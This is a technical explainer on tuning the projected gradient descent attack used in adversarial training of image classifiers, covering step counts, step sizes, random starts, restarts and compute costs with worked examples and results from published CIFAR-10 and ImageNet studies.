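# Setting the PGD attack used in adversarial training: steps, step size, starting point and restarts

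## What the training attack does and which settings it has

Adversarial training is a way to train neural networks, mainly image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. The network learns from copies of its training images that an attack has changed to raise the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image's pixels in a series of small steps. Whoever trains the model has to choose how many steps the attack takes, how large they are, where it starts and how many times it restarts. These choices affect both how well the model resists attack and how long training takes.

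An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let an attack change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinarily trained network that got 95.01% of the unaltered test images right, but 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the median image was misclassified after only three steps. Adversarial training helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. The adversarially trained network in the comparison by Shafahi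 and colleagues got 87.25% of unaltered images right, and 45.84% under the 20-step attack.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

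Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the change the attack makes and L the loss. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attack's budget. The allowed images therefore fill a box centred on x, with one dimension for every pixel value. The attacker's task, the inner problem, is to find the point in the box with the highest loss. The trainer's task, the outer problem, is to adjust the weights so that this highest loss is low.

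If a network's inner maximum were low on every image, no change within the budget could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum for a network of useful size. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that the problem is NP-hard. Training therefore uses an attack that finds a high loss but cannot prove that it is the highest. The attack's settings determine how good this approximation is and how much computation it takes.

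### The attack, step by step

The simplest approximation treats the loss as linear near the image. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ. Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ is at the end of its range that has the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change under this approximation is δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) for every pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, normally the size of the whole budget, to a corner of the box. That corner is a good answer if the loss is close to linear across the box, but it can be a poor one if the loss curves.

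PGD takes shorter steps and works out the gradient afresh after each of them:

δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δₖ, y)), −ε, ε )

The gradient is again with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size, which is how far one step moves each pixel value. It is separate from the learning rate, which controls changes to the weights. Clipping replaces any entry of δ above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. This returns the point to the nearest place inside the box, which is the "projection" in the attack's name. The word "descent" is a little misleading because the attack increases the loss. Implementations usually add a second clip that keeps the altered image within the valid range of pixel values.

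Taking only the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel moves by exactly α whether it affects the loss greatly or barely. Mądry and colleagues preferred this form because it makes the step size simpler to choose. K steps of size α can move a pixel at most Kα from its starting point, and this total travel can be compared directly with the budget.

A made-up image with two pixels illustrates how the attack works. The changes to the two pixels are a and b, and all changes are in units of 1/255. Near the image, the loss is L = 1 + 0.05a − 0.01(b + 4)², which rises steadily with a and peaks at b = −4 for any given a. Its gradient is (0.05, −0.02(b + 4)). The budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the attack starts at the randomly drawn point (5, −3).

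| Stage | Change (a, b) | Loss | Gradient there | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, −3) | 1.24 | (0.05, −0.02) | (+2, −2) |
| After step 1 | (7, −5) | 1.34 | (0.05, +0.02) | (+2, +2) |
| After step 2 | (9, −3), clipped to (8, −3) | 1.39 | (0.05, −0.02) | |

The unaltered image has a loss of 0.84, and the highest loss within the budget is 1.40, at (8, −4). Two steps bring the attack very close to this maximum. More steps of the same size don't help because the first pixel stays at the edge of the box while the second jumps between −5 and −3, passing over the peak each time. In real attacks, Doldo and colleagues also observed PGD cycling on the edge of the box, often between just two points, on images that it could not get the network to misclassify.

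FGSM from the unaltered image would do worse here. The gradient at (0, 0) is (0.05, −0.08), so the single step of 8 goes to (8, −8), well past the peak in b, for a loss of 1.24. But steps can also be too short. Two steps of 2 from the unaltered image reach only (4, −4), with a loss of 1.20, because they move each pixel by at most 4 in total and the first pixel needed to move 8.

### One training iteration

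The attack that runs inside the training loop is the training attack. A later test of the finished model uses an evaluation attack, which may have quite different settings. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, set out the loop in pseudocode, and for one batch of images it comes to this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels (128 is a common batch size on CIFAR-10).
2. Give each image a starting change δ, either zero or a random point within the budget.
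3. Repeat K times: run the network on x + δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take one sign step, clip.
4. Run the network on the final x + δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

The loop then discards δ. When the same image comes up in the next pass through the data, the attack starts again against a network whose weights have since changed.

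Apart from the budget, the attack has four settings: the number of steps K, the step size α, the starting point and the number of restarts. An attack with K steps is usually called PGD-K. The starting point is chosen in the second stage of the loop; a random start draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε. A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random start and keeps whichever result is worst for the network. Mądry and colleagues used random starts in training but saw no benefit in restarting within a batch, since each image gets a new start the next time it appears.

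The weight update holds δ fixed, even though the attack computed δ using those same weights. Danskin's theorem is the justification for this. It says that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the maximum itself. In practice, common network components such as the ReLU make the loss non-smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout their training runs.

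The settings control the second gap. If the attack stops at a point where the loss is far below the true maximum, an update can lower the loss at that point without reducing a higher loss elsewhere in the box. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly becomes nearly perfect against them and loses almost all resistance to PGD.

### What an attack step costs

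Each step of the attack needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient at the pixels. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the change the previous one produced. After K steps, the weight update needs one more forward and backward pass, which is all that ordinary training needs. Adversarial training with PGD-K therefore takes about K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, as Shafahi and colleagues state. With R separate runs of the attack for each batch, it takes roughly RK + 1 times as much.

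Wong and colleagues describe the slowdown more loosely as a factor of K, but they also say that one epoch of single-step training takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, which matches K + 1 for K = 1.

Measured training times are somewhat shorter than the rule predicts. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for ordinary training, 2,053 for PGD-2 and 5,157 for PGD-7. PGD-2 therefore took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long, while the rule predicts 3 and 8. The three times fit a formula of 811 minutes plus about 621 per attack step almost exactly, so an attack step took about three quarters as long as an ordinary training step. This is plausible because an attack step doesn't update weights or load new images.

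*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also splits epoch time into a fixed part for ordinary training and an additional part for each attack step. It reports 13.4 seconds an epoch for three steps and implies about 110 seconds for forty. These figures give roughly 2.6 seconds per attack step plus a fixed 5.5 seconds, so in this set-up an attack step took only about half as long as an ordinary training step. K + 1 is a safe estimate for planning, but a short timing run on the actual hardware will give a better one.

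### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every change within the budget. Checking every change is intractable for the same reason that solving the inner problem is, so researchers run an evaluation attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

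The attack can undercount the network's failures but can't overcount them. Each altered image that the network misclassifies proves a failure, while an image that survives may still have a harmful change that the attack missed. If the network misclassifies a fraction E of the test images under attack, its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 1 − E. Stronger attacks find more failures and bring this upper bound closer to the true value.

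The bound depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7, which was its training attack, and 45.8% against PGD-20. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a network trained with standard PGD, which scored 51.81% under PGD-10, 50.34% under PGD-100 and 46.74% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. The ninety extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and switching to the more varied attacks in AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.6 points.

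The gap varies between models, which can change how methods rank. In *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one variant of the proposed training method has higher robust accuracy than an established competitor under PGD-20 (59.23% to 56.48%) but lower under AutoAttack (49.96% to 51.07%). A robust accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the name of the evaluation attack. In some settings, however, the gap is small. On ImageNet, Doldo and colleagues find that robust accuracy under plain PGD with a fixed step size is typically within one percentage point of the result from an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation.

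A lower bound on the share of robust images requires certification, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can change how the network classifies a given image. Provers fail to certify many images that are robust, so the true share may be higher than the share they certify. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two provers together certified 36% of the images and the upper bound was 48%, so the true share is between the two. Certification still takes a lot of computation for large networks, and for most adversarially trained models only the upper bound is available.

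### The original settings and today's default

Later work has treated two recipes from Mądry and colleagues as the starting point. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The MNIST budget is much larger, and with a budget above 0.5 an attack could turn every image the same uniform grey. Digits are simple enough, though, that the MNIST network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which had 100 steps and 20 restarts.

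Papers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have since settled on 10 steps of 2/255 at the same budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues used this setting on CIFAR-10 in 2020, after finding that more steps brought no significant gain. The same setting appears in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo and colleagues, 2026), and 2026 papers by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues.

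| Recipe | Budget | Steps | Step size | Total travel | Cost by the K + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 14/255 (1.75 × budget) | 8 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 (1.33 × budget) | 41 |
| Recent default, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 20/255 (2.5 × budget) | 11 |

In all three recipes, the steps add up to more than the distance from the unaltered image to the edge of the box. The recipes differ greatly in step size relative to the budget. One step covers a quarter of the budget on CIFAR-10 and a thirtieth on MNIST.

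The wide agreement on ten steps of 2/255 is weaker evidence for those settings than it looks. Wang and Liu say they adopted common settings to match earlier work, and Luo and colleagues wanted a uniform configuration to compare methods fairly. These are good reasons to use the default, but they don't involve a new search for the best value.

Not every paper uses the default. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses 7 steps of one fifth of the budget, or 1.6/255 each. On larger images, ten steps take so much compute that authors use far fewer. Luo and colleagues train on the full ImageNet dataset with two steps, citing computational efficiency and stability. Ye and colleagues also use two steps, at a budget of 4/255, on a subset of a hundred ImageNet classes. By the K + 1 rule, two steps take three times as much compute as ordinary training, while ten take eleven times as much.

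## Setting the step size relative to the budget

The step size doesn't affect training time, since ten steps of 1/255 take as long as ten steps of 4/255, but it does affect how well the attack searches the box. If the steps are too short for the number taken, the attack stops before it reaches the points with the highest loss, and if they are too long, it jumps over them. A suitable step size depends on the budget and the number of steps, and simple arithmetic gives a good first estimate.

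### How far the steps can carry a pixel

Take one pixel value whose change δ starts uniformly at random between −ε and ε, and suppose that the gradient at that pixel stays positive throughout the attack. (The negative case is a mirror image.) Each step adds α until clipping holds the pixel at ε, so after K steps the change is min(ε, δ₀ + Kα), where δ₀ is the starting value. The pixel gets to the edge if δ₀ is at least ε − Kα. Those starting values fill a stretch of length Kα out of a total of 2ε, which gives the reach rule:

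probability of reaching the correct edge = min(1, Kα / 2ε)

An attack that starts from the unaltered image must move each pixel exactly ε to reach the edge of the box, so all pixels reach it if Kα is at least ε, and none do otherwise. A random start puts some pixels on the opposite side of the box from the edge they need to reach, so they must move more than ε, and up to 2ε in the worst case.

The rule accounts for how many pixels fall short but not how far. The average remaining distance over the starting points is (2ε − Kα)² / (4ε) when Kα is below 2ε, and zero otherwise.

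| Steps and budget | Total travel | Pixels that reach the correct edge | Average distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 2/255, budget 8/255 | 2.5ε | 100% | 0 |
| 7 steps of 2/255, budget 8/255 | 1.75ε | 87.5% | 1.6% of ε |
| 7 steps of ε/5 | 1.4ε | 70% | 9% of ε |
| 40 steps of 0.01, budget 0.3 (MNIST) | 1.33ε | 67% | 11% of ε |
| 1 step of 1.25ε | 1.25ε | 62.5% | 14% of ε |
| 2 steps of ε/2 | ε | 50% | 25% of ε |

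The original seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe loses very little, because the one pixel in eight that misses the edge of its allowed range ends at most 2/255 away from it. The MNIST figure overstates the loss. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, and the clip to the valid range only lets a black pixel get brighter. Its allowed range is therefore 0.3 wide, which a total travel of 0.4 covers from any starting point. The single step of 1.25ε is the size at which Wong and colleagues stopped seeing gains in one-step training at 8/255.

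Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that twelve steps of ε/6 in a constant direction reach the surface of the box from any starting point, since they add up to 2ε, the width of the box. They use this to explain why taking more than twelve steps added little or no robustness.

In practice, a pixel's gradient sign can flip during the attack, either because the pixel passes a peak inside the box, as the second pixel did in the worked example, or because other pixels have moved. Mądry and colleagues found attacked images whose total change pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the two agreed less as the changes grew. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random point in its box, which is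 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, the cosine was 0.85 at the start of training and 0.04 after catastrophic overfitting. The reach rule is therefore a fair guide while the loss stays smooth across the box, but it becomes a poor one when the loss is jagged.

Total travel (the number of steps times the step size) beyond 2ε gives some protection against reversals. Each step in the wrong direction puts a pixel two steps behind. With ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, a pixel that starts at one edge of the box can reverse once on the way across and still reach the other edge. With seven steps, it would fall short even without a reversal.

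### Steps that are too short or too long

The two-pixel image from the previous section illustrates both errors. From the starting point (5, −3), where the loss is 1.24, two steps of 2 raised the loss to 1.39 out of a possible 1.40. Two steps of 0.5 reach only (6, −4), where the loss is 1.30, because the first pixel is still 2 short of the edge. Two steps of 8 go to (8, −8) and then to (8, 0). The loss at both points is 1.24, the same as at the start, and any further steps of 8 alternate between them. Short steps also work if there are enough of them, and six steps of 0.5 reach the exact maximum.

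A quantity from Wang, Ma and colleagues measures how much an attack has left undone. They call it FOSC, for first-order stationary condition, and with g as the gradient at the attack's final point it equals

c = Σ |gᵢ| · (ε − δᵢ · sign(gᵢ))

The bracket is the distance from pixel i to the edge its gradient points towards. FOSC therefore adds up each pixel's shortfall from the reach rule, weighted by how strongly that pixel affects the loss. It is zero when every pixel is at the correct edge or has zero gradient. When Wang, Ma and colleagues grouped attacked CIFAR-10 test images by FOSC, the groups with lower values had higher loss and lower accuracy.

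This measure is only a rough gauge for an individual image. In the two-pixel example, it is 0.64 after two steps of 8, which correctly indicates a bad result. But it is 0.10 after two steps of either 2 or 0.5, even though the losses differ, at 1.39 and 1.30 respectively.

Long steps also limit where a pixel can stop. If a whole number of steps fits across the box, a pixel that has touched an edge can then land only a whole number of steps from that edge. Steps of ε/4 leave nine possible positions, and steps of ε leave three. At α = 2ε, one step takes a pixel from anywhere in the box to an edge or past it, so only the two edges remain and every step of the attack ends in a corner of the box.

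If the loss is nearly linear, a corner of the box is a good place for the attack to end, as with FGSM. Oversized steps weaken the attack on pixels whose best value lies inside the box, and on images where the attack has to try several corners and ends on a poor one. Overshooting is therefore less harmful than stopping short, at least on networks with a fairly smooth loss.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case in which the steps were too short. In earlier work on classifiers for cybersecurity data, PGD was weaker than FGSM, which puzzled reviewers because PGD is supposed to refine FGSM. The follow-up kept ten steps and tested five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. The attack got stronger with every increase and overtook FGSM only at about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget in one step. If PGD does worse than FGSM on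 the same model and budget, the step size is the first thing to check.

The opposite warning sign is an attack that works best with very large steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models. The 2ε step worked best mainly on models with gradient masking, which are not robust but resist gradient attacks because their gradients are misleading.

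### Formulas in use

Practitioners mostly choose α by one of a few formulas. Some divide a fixed total distance by the number of steps, K. With α = 2ε/K, the steps total 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and α = 2.5ε/K adds a quarter more to allow for reversals. Others set α from the budget alone (α = ε/4) or keep it constant at 2/255. A mixed formula, α = max(1.25ε/K, 0.007), reduces the step as K grows, but never below 0.007, or about 1.8/255. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes ε/4 and 2ε/K as the two common choices for evaluation attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use both, with 2ε/K for ten-step training and ε/4 for their 50-step evaluation.

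The table gives the step size in units of 1/255, with the share of pixels that reach the correct edge from a random start.

| Formula | 10 steps, budget 8 | 2 steps, budget 8 | 10 steps, budget 16 | 10 steps, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε/K | 1.6 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 3.2 (100%) | 0.4 (100%) |
| 2.5ε/K | 2 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 0.5 (100%) |
| ε/4 | 2 (100%) | 2 (25%) | 4 (100%) | 0.5 (100%) |
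| Fixed 2/255 | 2 (100%) | 2 (25%) | 2 (62.5%) | 2 (100%) |
| max(1.25ε/K, 0.007) | 1.8 (100%) | 5 (62.5%) | 2 (62.5%) | 1.8 (100%) |

In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, all five formulas give a similar step size, between 1.6/255 and 2/255. The results differ more when someone changes the budget or the number of steps and keeps the rest of the recipe. With two steps, ε/4 and the fixed 2/255 move only a quarter of the pixels to the edge of the budget. At a budget of 16/255, a fixed step of 2/255 is too short for ten steps. At a budget of 2/255, the same step covers the entire budget, so once a pixel's perturbation has reached an edge, it can stop only at an edge or the centre.

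ε/4 needs at least eight steps for full reach. With more steps than that it does no harm, but it never gets finer, while 2ε/K turns extra steps into a finer search. With 40 steps at 8/255, the two formulas give 2/255 and 0.4/255.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends another formula, α = ε/K. This is the smallest step size that lets an attack starting from the unaltered input reach the perturbation limit ε in K steps. With a random start, it is too small for half of the pixels to reach the limit they are moving toward, so anyone who uses it should check where the attack starts.

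Every formula in this section assumes the sign step. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) searched seven step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε for its sign-based attack. For attacks that use the raw gradient, it searched step sizes from 1 to over 30,000, because raw gradients with respect to the pixels are tiny and vary in scale.

### Training with different step sizes

The discussion above covers only how strong the attack is. A stronger attack may not produce a more robust network, and only a few published experiments vary the step size in multi-step training while holding the number of steps fixed.

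In the supplement to *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with ten steps and a budget of 8/255, using a different step size for each model. They then attacked each model with ten-step PGD at a range of step sizes. For training steps above 2/255, accuracy on unaltered images stayed nearly the same and robustness changed only slightly. This is plausibly because, by the reach rule, ten steps achieve full reach at 1.6/255, so all of these models trained on attacks that could cross the box. The sweep tested the models only with ten-step PGD, which might miss small differences that AutoAttack would find.

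Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, also on CIFAR-10, with step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best robustness against all of their test attacks, and ε/8 gave the worst. The final training loss was almost the same for every step size, so it did not reflect these differences in robustness, but the FOSC values clustered closer to zero for the two best step sizes.

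The paper gives the number of steps for this sweep as 20 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 10, steps of ε/8 would get 62.5% of pixels to the edge, which would explain the poor result. If it was 20, all pixels would get there, and the poor result must have another cause.

The clearest numbers come from training with two steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using five random seeds for each setting, and evaluated them with PGD-50-10, which uses 50 steps and 10 restarts.

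| Two-step training attack | Pixels that can reach the edge | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, α = ε/2 | 50% | 45.06% ± 0.44 |
| Random start, α = ε | 100% | 48.07% ± 0.52 |
| Unaltered start, α = ε/2 | 100% | 48.43% ± 0.40 |

When the attack started at a random point, doubling the step size from ε/2 to ε raised robust accuracy by three points. The ε/2 step did just as well when the attack started at the unaltered image, from which two steps are exactly enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball. Whether the attack can reach the whole ε-ball explains these results better than step size alone, since the two models trained with full reach used different step sizes and both beat the model trained without it.

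Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that poor step sizes have made some published baselines look weak. They cite a three-step baseline from earlier work that scored 32.51%, while their own two-step model scored 48.43% under a stronger attack. The training schedules may also have differed, so the step size is only one possible cause.

### Changing the step size during the attack

Long steps cross the box quickly, while short steps settle close to a peak in the loss. An attack that starts with long steps and then shortens them should therefore do better than one with a fixed step size.

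Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, on this idea. The attack starts with steps of 2ε and decides at a series of checkpoints whether to halve them. In a 100-step run the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time first and makes its decisions more often towards the end. It halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

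- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. Each move adds three quarters of the new step to a quarter of the previous move, which reduces the jumping that long steps cause.

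Among fixed-step attacks on the same 43 models, steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, averaging 54.84%. Auto-PGD averaged 54.00%, an improvement of less than one point over this fixed step. When all the attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step attacks on 32 of the 43 models.

The case for Auto-PGD is weaker in training, because its schedule suits long attacks. In a ten-step run the same formula puts the first three checkpoints at steps 3, 5 and 6, so the attack would take more than half of its steps at ε/2 or above before it could reach ε/4. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses Auto-PGD as its training attack, but its experiments concern the optimiser that updates the weights, so they don't show how much the adaptive steps contribute.

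The closest thing to a test is *A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which learns its attack during training. A small additional network chooses the step size and the type of step for each image at each stage of the attack. Against four trained models, ten learned steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points more than ten ordinary PGD steps of 2/255. This was close to the effect of twenty ordinary steps, but took only about 7% more time than ten.

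On CIFAR-10 with a small network, training with the learned attack raised the best robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.17 points, from 52.79% to 52.96%. Gowal and colleagues found that identical training runs vary by more than this (±0.23 points), although they used a larger network and a stronger evaluation. With a larger network, training with the learned attack raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.04% to 48.36%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.30% to 84.54%. The method also changes the type of step, so these results don't show the effect of step size alone.

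The small network gained more on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where its best robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 53.36% to 56.76%. The ordinary attack in that comparison took ten steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, which moves 62.5% of pixels to the edge of the budget from a random start. A longer fixed step might have produced some of the improvement, though the two models were almost level by the last epoch.

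Random step sizes are a simpler alternative. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for every pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average is a. Pixels that move by different amounts each time are less likely to fall into the two-point cycles that trap ordinary PGD. With ten steps averaging 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, about 98% of pixels would still reach the correct edge.

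Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of random size lowered accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 steps of fixed size. With 100 steps, the results were almost the same, at 45.20% for random sizes and 45.29% for fixed. On MNIST, random sizes lowered accuracy by 0.8 points more than fixed sizes at 100 steps and 0.9 points more at 500. Chiang and colleagues propose the method for adversarial training because it adds no computation, but they tested it only in attacks on networks that were already trained.

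*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a single fixed step size makes training brittle, because small steps waste computation and large ones can diverge. Its method estimates the curvature of the loss from how much the gradient changed over the last move, uses that estimate to set the step, and then shortens the step until the loss rises by enough. Divergence is a greater concern for this method, which moves along the raw gradient, than for sign steps with clipping, which can cycle but can't leave the box. Each trial step also needs another forward pass, which is hard to justify in a ten-step training attack. Curvature-based steps may be more useful in one-step training, which *SORA* (2026) addresses.

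### How much precision the choice needs

For multi-step training with a random start, the experiments suggest keeping the total travel at 2ε or more and each step at about ε/2 or less. With ten steps and ε = 8/255, the step size can be anywhere from 1.6/255 to 4/255, and the usual 2/255 is towards the low end. Tuning within that range is unlikely to change robust accuracy by much, although the evidence comes mainly from small networks and CIFAR-10. Going below the range is riskier, since the two-step models lost three points when half of the pixels couldn't reach the edge. With fewer than four steps, the two conditions can't both be met, and the two-step results suggest that being able to reach the edge matters more than keeping the steps small.

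Evaluation attacks run longer and benefit from a little more tuning. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 in 150-step attacks and found that ε/10 worked best on average. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that a step size of 0.01 made the attack stronger against their model than 0.007 did, and they retuned the step size for each budget.

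A trainer can check a step size without training a second model by freezing a checkpoint, running the training attack on a few batches at the current step size, half that size and double that size, and comparing the average losses. If one of the alternatives reaches a clearly higher loss in the same number of steps, the current step size is making the attack weaker than it could be. Wang, Ma and colleagues found much lower FOSC values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so a step size that is adequate early in training may not be adequate later. The check should therefore use a checkpoint from late in training.

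## Choosing the number of steps

The number of steps largely determines how long adversarial training takes. Robustness improves quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, networks trained with seven or ten steps have robust accuracy one to three points higher than networks trained with two, and sixteen steps add only about another half a point. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy is still rising at 30 steps.

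### Why later steps gain less

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image and recorded the loss after every step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose steadily and then levelled off after a small number of steps. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at widely separated points in the box, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. So once the loss has levelled off, following gradients can raise it only a little further.

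Clipping alone explains part of this plateau. Suppose the loss is linear across the box, the budget is 8/255, each step is 2/255 and the attack starts at a random point. The average pixel then starts 8/255 from the edge it needs to reach, and the earlier formula gives an average remaining distance of (16 − 2k)² / 32 after k steps, in units of 1/255. Because the loss is linear, the share of the distance covered is also the expected share of the possible rise in loss.

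| Steps taken | Share of the possible rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 8 | 100% |

The first step provides 23% of the rise in the loss and the eighth less than 2%, because by then most pixels are already at the edge of the box and clipping cancels their moves. Real loss functions are curved, so steps after the eighth still help somewhat. They move pixels back if their gradient has changed sign and bring others closer to maxima inside the box.

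The number of steps PGD needs varies widely between images, and averages hide this. When Doldo and colleagues attacked defended ImageNet models, most of the images that PGD could get misclassified took relatively few steps, but some took thousands. A training attack short enough to be practical will always miss the images that need the most steps.

The weight update uses only the attack's final point. If ten steps come close to the highest loss that PGD can find, sixteen steps produce an image with only slightly higher loss, and the update changes little. By the K + 1 rule, the six extra steps increase training compute by 55%.

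### A step sweep on CIFAR-10

The most complete published sweep is in the appendix to the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network with 36 million parameters, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and between 1 and 16 attack steps. They tested it with a much stronger attack than plain PGD, combining Auto-PGD with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. They repeated the sweep with 500,000 extra training images from the web, labelled by another classifier.

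| Steps | Step size | Total travel | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Unaltered images, extra data | Robust accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 10/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 14.3/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% |
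| 10 | 0.007 | 17.9/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 28.6/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% |

The step size of 0.007 is about 1.8/255. The main text of the study instead gives 2/255 for the ten-step baseline, which would let each pixel move up to 20/255 in total. Either step size is large enough for every pixel to cross the box.

Dividing each gain by the number of added steps gives the return on each extra forward and backward pass.

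| Change in steps | Gain | Gain per added pass | Gain, extra data | Gain per added pass, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.27 | 14.27 | 12.14 | 12.14 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 4 to 8 | 2.14 | 0.54 | 2.44 | 0.61 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 10 to 16 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

In the study's text, the gain from four steps to eight is 2.59 points, but the table gives 50.05 − 47.91 = 2.14. The other two gains in the same sentence match the table. Two digits were most likely swapped, since 50.50 in place of 50.05 would give exactly 2.59.

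The gain from using two steps instead of one doesn't reliably indicate how much further steps will help, because single-step training is prone to its own kind of collapse. Beyond two steps, the gains are small, comparable to the variation between training runs with identical settings.

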